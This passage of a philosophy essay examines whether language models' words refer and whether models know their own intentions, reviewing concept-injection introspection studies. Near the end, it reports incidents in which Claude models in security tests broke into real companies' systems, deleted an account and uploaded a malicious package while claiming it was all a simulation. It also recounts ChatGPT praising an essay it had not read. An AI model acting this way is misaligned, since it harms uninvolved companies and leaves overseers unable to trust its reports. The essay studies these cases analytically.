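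Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that they cannot. They point out that engineers can train the same kind of network on brain scans or protein structures, and that nothing in the numbers it processes marks them as standing for words. They also say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only of the model's first step. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, the model then repeatedly updates its encoding of each word using the words before it. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite evidence that the updated encodings distinguish the senses of ambiguous words. So a model can distinguish the two senses of "bat", but this does not show that it intends to say anything about either kind of bat.

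According to Stone and Stojnić, even human speakers do not need such intentions. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might slip and say "Rats belong to the family felidae". She has said something false about rats, although she did not intend to use that word. On their account, her word is "rats" because the mechanism that produces her speech selected it from her vocabulary, and she acquired it from others who used it. Models also acquire words from human text and select them mechanically. Stone and Stojnić compare a model to a chess program, whose outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intend to follow the rules.

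The slip of the tongue shows that people do not have to intend every word they say. It is weaker evidence about Kripke's condition, which concerns how a speaker first takes up a word. When the woman learned "rat", she may have intended to use it as others did. But the chess comparison gives some reason to think that outputs can be meaningful without any such intention. Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the model itself means anything by them. If they are right, a model's words could get their content in the way externalism describes without the model having any thoughts or aims.

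### A new name for Robespierre

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, begin with a view on which models are like photocopiers. A photocopied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even if the machine copied it by accident, because the original was about him. Models also produce new sentences, but these can get their meaning from human text too. If a simple program replaced the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama", the new sentence would be false but still meaningful, because the program took the name and the sentence structure from human text. Lederman and Mahowald think that models similarly inherit the meaning of words from their training text, and that their sentences make sense because the sentences in that text did.

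New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some true facts. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", a figure in the French Revolution who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him in the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald look for human intentions that could give a new name invented by a language model its reference. The people who rated the model's responses might supply them, but a model trained without such ratings could probably invent names too. The model's creators might have intended its words to refer, but another team could have built the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. The user might have intended the new name to refer to whomever the text describes, but a program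 that generates random text could have produced the same prompt by chance. Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to the reader most promising, although a reader can also find meaning in marks the wind has made in sand.

It would be simpler to say that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should count the new names as some evidence that models have intentions.

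Stone and Stojnić reply with a human example. A friend playing the same game means to describe Paul Barras, another revolutionary, but misremembers the history and lists facts about Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić think her text is still about Robespierre. This example suggests that a description can give a new name its reference even if the speaker had someone else in mind. But the friend was trying to name someone, so the example does not show that a name could get a reference if nobody was trying to name anyone.

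Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats the connection between words and world as a matter of degree. He argues that models do fairly well on the functional side, the role words play in the system, but have only a weak place in a linguistic community and only indirect causal contact with the world. This seems reasonable, but Kripke's condition is not obviously a matter of degree, because the man with the aardvark either meant to use the name as others did or did not.

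### Whether models have intentions

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models have internal states that represent the world, but find the evidence on whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions inconclusive. They consider instability the most serious problem. A slight change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest in reply that each conversation may involve a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different outputs.

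Philosophers still disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply that agents built on language models can have both. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) finds good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, but acknowledges that this is disputed. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that fluent language gives people a strong impression of a mind even when there is too little evidence for one.

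Desires are not enough for intentions. Intending also requires a kind of commitment, and Stone and Stojnić doubt that models make it. The second phase of training usually relies on a reward model, a program that scores responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. It scores individual texts, and nothing ensures that it consistently favors those that express a given claim.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, looked for intentions inside a model instead. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they required a goal to exist before the action, to allow different ways of carrying it out, and to last until the action is finished. They asked a coding model to program two to four steps in order, where one step might be to check whether a list contains any palindromes. They found 122 attention heads, components that collect information from earlier in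 the text, whose outputs encoded the next step. From those outputs, they could get a correct description of the step about 90 percent of the time three tokens (words or pieces of words) before the model started it. When they copied the outputs into a run in another programming language, the model usually wrote code for the same step in that language.

The encoding also lasted while the model wrote the code. This was puzzling because a model of this kind cannot carry an internal state forward through a long stretch of text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading the task in the prompt and comparing it with what it has written so far. They could redirect the model to a different step by changing what the heads read partway through a step.

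On this account, the model is like a shopper who remembers nothing and checks his list before every move. If someone secretly replaced "butter" with "margarine", he would get margarine without having changed his mind. People rely on lists too, but a person who has settled on buying butter will usually ask a shop assistant if the shelf is empty. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied do not reliably persist when they meet obstacles. So the states they found have some features of intentions but lack much of the firmness that separates an intention from a passing plan. If the model takes its goal from the prompt each time, what the goal is about plausibly depends on what the words in the prompt mean.

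### Three comparisons with slow switching

Suppose that botanists swap the names "elm" and "beech" after a model has been trained, and the model still produces the sentence "Beeches have smooth grey bark". The change in the language around the model corresponds to Oscar's move to Twin Earth. If a word's history fixes its reference, the sentence is still about beeches and still true, like the same sentence in an old gardening book. Stone and Stojnić would say that the botanists have introduced a new word with an old spelling. But if readers' understanding fixes the meaning, the sentence has become false, even though the model hasn't changed.

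The comparison fails because Oscar acquires a new concept by living on Twin Earth for years, whereas the model's weights are fixed, so the new community's usage can reach it only through prompts. Goldstein and Levinstein note that models can adapt to examples in a prompt but do not retain what they learn for later conversations. If a gardener describes her "beech" in a way that fits only an elm, the model's reply may well use the word as she does. Its usage would then change within seconds, and change back when the next user started a conversation.

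Retraining is more like slow switching, because new text gradually changes the weights and could connect an old word to a new thing. But if engineers retrained the model on gardening books written after the swap, its sentences about bark would change and anyone could notice, whereas Oscar's switch didn't change what he said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a case closer to Oscar's. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. If the community's texts had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs as one trained on ours.

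They conclude that a model's outputs do not depend on the meaning of its training text in the way Lederman and Mahowald suppose. An externalist could reply that the same is true of Oscar and Twin Oscar. The reply works best for hidden differences like the one between water and twin water, since people probably wouldn't write the same sentences about very different things.

Engineers could train a model on texts from Earth and then on texts from Twin Earth in 1750. On Cappelen and Dever's principle, its word "water" would come to refer to twin water once that liquid had become the main source of its information, and its outputs would not show when this happened. Unlike Oscar's neighbors, though, the engineers could look up which texts they had used and keep a copy of the old weights. Boghossian's memory argument also hardly applies to a model that has no record of its earlier conversations.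 If engineers saved those conversations and added them to later prompts, the word "water" in the saved text would plausibly still be about water, much as Burge thinks an old memory keeps its content. The retrained model might then reason fallaciously, as Oscar does about the lake of his childhood.

A model can also resemble a switched traveler without any retraining, because its training text comes from many communities at once. It includes British and American recipes, which use "chicory" for different plants. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that the reference of a model's words may often be indeterminate as a result, but point out that people also belong to several communities. Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem for Cappelen and Dever, using the name "Muhammad". They argue that, on Cappelen and Dever's view, if a famous boxer were the main source of what a model had learned about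 the name, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer.

That result is absurd, but a defender could apply the principle to each use of a name in its context, since models encode names differently in different contexts. Likewise, a prompt that mentions a British supermarket may be enough to connect "chicory" with the British plant. Oscar had no such clues, whereas a model's training text may even include dictionary entries that explain both uses of the word. This makes a model more like Goldberg's informed traveler. It can correctly describe both plants, but there may be no answer to which one it "meant" in a recipe for chicory salad.

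### What "be helpful" asks for

Developers often say that they train models to be helpful. Stone and Stojnić quote Long Ouyang and colleagues, who explained in 2022 that this means models "should help the user solve their task". Stone and Stojnić also discuss a conversation with ChatGPT that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked it to help choose which of her essays to send to a literary agent. When she gave it a link to one, it called the essay "stunning", although it had not retrieved the text. If ChatGPT was aiming to help her choose, it failed, but if it was aiming to produce a reply that people would like, it may have succeeded, at least until she found out that it had not read the essay.

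The trainers meant the model to help her, but a purpose that people have in training something is not automatically an aim of the thing they train. Parents may send their daughter to piano lessons to make her a musician, while she aims only to get through the hour. *Does ChatGPT refer?* (2025) argues that a model's outputs can have meaning because its designers gave it a function, and one might try to explain its aims in the same way. But what the trainers meant determines what they would count as a failure of training, which may be different from the model failing to do what it aims to do.

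The responses that earned high ratings more plausibly fix the content of a trained aim, because they actually shaped the model's behavior. Stone and Stojnić report that raters without expert knowledge often prefer a response that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that corrects the mistake. Training on such ratings could produce an aim of pleasing people, which is the stable goal that Goldstein and Levinstein suggested.

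The rated examples may still not settle what the model's aim is. Samples of water could fix what "water" meant for Putnam's speakers because they intended the word to apply to whatever was the same liquid as the samples. Many highly rated responses helped the user, pleased the rater and sounded confident, and the model has no intention that picks out one of these features as the one that matters. But helping and pleasing are easier to tell apart than water and twin water were in 1750. Researchers can look for cases in which the helpful answer is unwelcome and see which answer the model tends to give. If it tends to give the welcome one, that is evidence that its aim is closer to pleasing than to helping.

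The community's usage matters most when someone puts the aim into words. If a developer writes "be helpful" in a prompt, "helpful" has its ordinary English meaning, and a model that re-reads its goal from the prompt would plausibly take its aim from that meaning. An aim that exists only as a tendency in the weights contains no words to interpret. Other people's usage could fix such an aim only if the model deferred to them, like the gardener who intends to plant whatever the experts call "elm". Such deference would require the kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have.

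The content of a model's words and the content of its aims could therefore come from different parts of its training. Suppose a model writes "My aim is to be helpful". The word "helpful" may have its public meaning because the model learned it from millions of people's writing. If the ratings gave the model the aim of pleasing the user instead, the sentence would be meaningful but false.

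## What tests show about language models' knowledge of their own thoughts and aims

A model that produces the sentence "My aim is to be helpful" may just be repeating a pattern from its training text. If so, the sentence is not evidence about the model's aims, even if it is true. Researchers have therefore looked for self-reports that depend on the model's internal states. Some tests concern the content of an internal state, others the kind of state it is, and a few the model's aims.

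### What would count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose that a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

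Comșa and Shanahan's positive example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. They set an older Gemini model to a low temperature and asked it to estimate the setting without telling it the value. It answered that the temperature was probably low, because its recent replies had been consistent and accurate. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the setting affected the text, which in turn affected the report.

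But the model reached its answer by reading its own output, much as Ryle thought people learn about their minds by observing their behavior. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model that sees the same text can judge the temperature just as well. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence also tends to report a high temperature afterward, whatever the actual setting. So the example does not show that a model has peculiar access, in Byrne's sense, to its own states.

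*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026, first released in 2025) sets a stricter standard for introspection. Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, requires that the report not rely on the model's earlier output, and that the model register something about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" only because of the stimulation. Lindsey would not count this report as introspection, even though it is true.

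The "love" case resembles Burge's basic self-knowledge, because the state itself supplies the content of the report. Lindsey is therefore looking for something that Burge's guarantee does not require. But Burge would require the model to think the thought, and it may produce the sentence without doing so.

### Naming an inserted concept

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Lindsey's method, concept injection, researchers record the activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtract the average activations for prompts about other things. They treat the difference as the model's representation of bread and add it to the activations while the model answers a question that does not mention bread. Since they know what they added, they can check the model's report against it.

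In *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues applied the method to six models that process both images and text. They told each model that an experimenter might inject a thought, showed it a plain grey image, and asked what it saw, whether there was an injected thought and what the thought was. Google's Gemma-3-27B reported the injection and named the concept, without claiming to see it in the image, for 35 percent of 150 concepts. It reported an injection in only three of 972 trials without one.

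An injected concept makes a model more likely to produce the matching word whatever the question is, so naming the concept might reflect only that effect. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore injected the same concepts and asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma gave the exact word 3 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they asked about injected thoughts. It was the only model to show such an advantage when asked about injected thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61 percent of the injections but gave the exact word in only 3 percent of trials.

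Lindsey tested whether Claude models could detect 50 injected concepts. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named about 20 percent of them, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the concept from its own words. In one of the many failures, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied that there was any injected thought, but added that the ocean remained calm.

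*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected an injection in 54 percent of its coherent replies, but it never named the right concept in more than 14 percent. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should have been related to the injected concept, but they were not. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual but not what it is, and that they name the right concept only because injecting it makes them more likely to say the word.

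Gemma's results seem to count against this explanation, because Gemma seldom named the inserted concept when asked for the first word that came to mind. But small changes of wording can greatly change a model's answers. With nothing inserted, Qwen gave "apple" a 97 percent probability when Lederman and Mahowald asked it to name a word, and about 2 percent when they asked for the first word that came to mind. The answer to a control question is therefore weak evidence of how an inserted concept would affect the answer to a differently worded question.

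If Lederman and Mahowald are right, these models detect that there is something to report but are usually wrong about its content. Bernecker's thinker is in the opposite position, since she knows the content of her state but may be wrong about her attitude. Burge's guarantee does not rule out the models' error, because a guess that the injected thought is about apples need not contain that thought.

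### Thoughts, sights and instructions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell an injected thought from something it sees. Gemma reported the injected concept as an object in a blank image in 23 percent of trials, and in 51 percent when they doubled the strength of the injection. When the image showed an unrelated object, Gemma correctly reported the thought only 3 percent of the time, down from 35 percent. With a different wording of the instructions, it reported injected thoughts for 93 percent of pictures even though nobody had injected any. For example, it reported a thought of temptation when shown an apple and a thought of loyalty when shown a dog.

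Claude models did better on a simpler test. Lindsey inserted a concept into each model while it read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the models he tested succeeded at both tasks more often than chance. So a model can retrieve either the text or the inserted concept when the question specifies which. This does not show that it could say where a concept came from if the question left that open.

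Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's main test, the model's state was unusual only in the trials where experimenters altered its activations. They added trials that left the activations alone but included a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some subject. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered a separate answer for changes to the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. The models may therefore have been reporting that something was unusual, rather than that their internal states had been changed.

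Training can improve performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Rivera and Africa gave a model a little extra training, and it then detected up to 95.5 percent of injections and named 71 percent of concepts that were not in the training. This could mean that models have an ability they seldom use. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may instead add a mechanism for one task.

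The task may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations for one of them and asked which one. In their best setting, the fully trained base model was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99 percent of the time. The classifier had reached 98 percent early in training, when the model's answers were still no better than chance, and it beat chance even on an untrained network. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model that finds it may have no wider access to its own processing.

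A model's denial is not good evidence either. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes open models that register injections internally but deny them in their output. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern. When a model answered no after an injection, its middle layers often favored "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without an injection, but the later layers suppressed the difference.

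In all these tests, a model has to tell a thought from something seen, from text, or from no thought. None of them tests whether it can tell a belief from a wish or an intention, which was the novelist's difficulty. Researchers would need their own way of telling a model's intentions from its predictions before they could design such a test.

### Models that predict themselves

One way to study a model's aims is to ask it what it would do. In a 2024 study summarized in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first model's behavior from records of its past behavior. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it used information that its past behavior did not reveal.

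In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues tested models' knowledge of language and found no such advantage. They asked models to judge sentences, for example on whether they were grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. According to Lindsey, Song and colleagues argue that models generally predict similar models better, and that a model is most similar to itself.

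Even if Binder's result holds, a model might predict its answer by running through the processing that would produce it. Singh and colleagues do not count this as introspection in the strong sense, because the model would not be representing its own states. Philosophers who doubt that people know their own minds by looking inward may see this as less of a problem. A model that worked out what it would do by working out what to do would be using a method like the one Moran describes for intentions. But unlike a person who decides this way, a model making a hypothetical prediction does not commit itself to anything.

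Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) studied lasting dispositions by training models to make risky choices and then asking them about their attitude to risk. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had told them so. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give randomly chosen weights to the features of options, and the model could report those weights fairly accurately. The researchers acknowledged that it might be drawing on stored knowledge about itself rather than observing its decisions as it made them. Knowing a disposition is also not the same as knowing an intention, since a person may know that he is inclined to take risks without knowing whether he intends to place a bet tonight.

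### "Did you mean to say that?"

Another of Lindsey's tests bears more closely on whether models know what they intend. He gave a Claude model a sentence and asked what word came to mind when it read the sentence. He wrote the model's reply himself, using a random word such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

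He then repeated the test, but inserted the concept of bread into the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the false reply. The visible conversation was the same, yet the model now often accepted "bread" as the word it had meant to say. It sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case it started to explain but stopped because the explanation was too strange.

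Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. Inserting an unrelated concept did not have the same effect, so the model was not merely confused by the interference. The model could still copy out the original sentence, so the inserted concept had not replaced what it was reading. Inserting the matching concept after the false reply, while the model read the question about that reply, did not have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. In Opus 4.1, it was greatest when Lindsey inserted the concept a little over halfway through the model's layers, compared with about two-thirds of the way through for the injected-thought test. He concluded that the two tests probably depend on different mechanisms.

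The text was the same with and without the inserted concept, but the model's answer changed. This suggests that the model uses something it computed before the reply, rather than working out from the text alone what it would probably have said. Timing mattered similarly for the people in Wegner and Wheatley's pointer experiment.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) studied what information a model uses to judge whether it began an answer itself. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. With prompts of this kind, the model usually settles on a topic before it produces its first word. They then started its answer with "Haggis is" and asked whether someone else had written the beginning. The model often detected this. But when they replaced the activations it had stored while reading the question with those for "Describe haggis", it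 almost always accepted the beginning as its own. When the model had chosen its own topic freely, the same kind of replacement could lead it to report that someone else had started the answer. This happened in all eight subject areas they tried.

The replacement had this effect even when researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. So the model seems to compare its answer with a stored topic only when someone asks. It cannot have been checking only whether the answer suited the request, because it still detected "Haggis is" when the request was to think of a food, which that answer fits. Such a check could otherwise explain the effect, since the replacement changes the model's record of the request as well as any plan, and an answer about pizza does not fit a request to describe haggis.

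It is less clear that the stored state is an intention. Lindsey describes it as the model's earlier prediction of its next word, and calls it an intention because the model's predictions produce its answers. But an intention is also a standard for judging what one does. In Anscombe's example, when a shopper's basket does not match his list, the mistake is in the basket. When the model calls "bread" an accident, it likewise places the mistake in what it said. However, it may have learned to apologize for odd answers without having settled on any other word. The test gives good evidence that a model's report about what it meant can depend on its earlier internal state, but much weaker evidence that the model had made a decision.

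If the inserted concept would have led a model deceived in this way to say "bread", the model may be right about what it was going to say and mistaken only about having said it.

### Knowing the task but not the target

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models were taking security tests in which they had to attack a fictional target and find hidden information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected.

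Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information in its intended target. It searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name, then downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. When Anthropic later paused the transcript at various points and asked about the target, the model answered 89 percent of the time that the company was real, and 75 percent of the time that it had permission to enter the company's systems. Adding evidence that the company was real did not change what the model did. Adding a notice forbidding access reduced the rate at which it acted against the company from about 69 to 23 percent, and a direct prohibition from the person giving the task reduced it to zero.

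This error was about Opus 4.7's circumstances, not the content of its thoughts, since it was using "company" and "permission" in their usual senses. If a model can know what it is doing, Opus 4.7 knew that it was looking for a hidden name. It did not know that it was also attacking a company that had never agreed to take part. Similarly, Anscombe could know that she was opening the window without knowing that she was lighting up the wall. But Opus 4.7 had more reason to check. Whenever Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it conceded that its actions were not permitted.

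A second model, which Anthropic had not released, reasoned for some time about whether the internet it had reached was real. It concluded that it was in a replica and broke into several outside systems, then stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. Anthropic showed a separate copy of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time. The copy judged that 66 percent of the evidence showed the internet was real, while the original had interpreted only 31 percent that way. The model's statements about its own aims were also unreliable. In 225 of 300 replies, it said that it would not continue if it knew the target was real, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated.

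The case of Claude Mythos 5 is harder to describe as an honest mistake. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it, and used a password from one of them to enter a company's database. It repeatedly wrote that everything was a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted that the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' statements about their beliefs.

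Anthropic had several reasons for doubt. Separate copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79 percent of the evidence came from real systems, whereas the original had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. When the model was given stronger evidence of reality just before the decision to upload the package, it wrote that its target might be real about 88 percent of the time, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

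If Mythos 5 had acted only because it misunderstood its circumstances, evidence about them should have changed its behavior. It may instead have been determined to finish the task and used the idea that it was in a simulation to justify continuing. Anthropic found only weak signs that the model privately doubted its own explanation, and no evidence that it was knowingly misleading anyone. Anthropic's change of mind fits Wright's view that what an agent says about its intentions should be accepted until there is evidence of self-deception, because the model's behavior provided such evidence.

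### Telling a concept from its twin

In the concept tests, researchers grade a model's reply by comparing words. Suppose they insert the concept of water, using activations they obtained by giving the model a prompt with the word "water" in it. If the model answers that its injected thought is about water, they mark the answer correct because it uses the same word as the prompt.

Like the model trained on English*, a model trained on Twin Earth texts that matched ours word for word would have the same weights as ours, so the inserted activations and the answer would also be the same. If the model's words are about anything, externalists can say that the thought and the answer would both be about twin water, so the answer would again be correct. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a model can tell water from twin water. The same is true of Oscar, who would also pass such a test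 on either planet.

Researchers could test concepts that people write about differently. For example, they could record a model's activations for "chicory" in a British recipe and in an American one, insert each in turn, and ask the model which plant the thought was about. A model that answered correctly would have some comparative knowledge of the two concepts. It could do this only because its training text describes one plant as having curly leaves and the other as small and pale, so it couldn't distinguish two concepts if the texts about them were the same.

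The test of what a model meant to say has the same limit. If the model accepts "water" as the word it intended, that may show that the word matches its earlier state, but the two would match equally well if both concerned twin water. The researchers cannot settle the question by looking at the activations either. Lindsey admits that it is hard to establish exactly what such a pattern means to a model, and that the pattern he calls "bread", after the word in his prompt, may carry other meanings.
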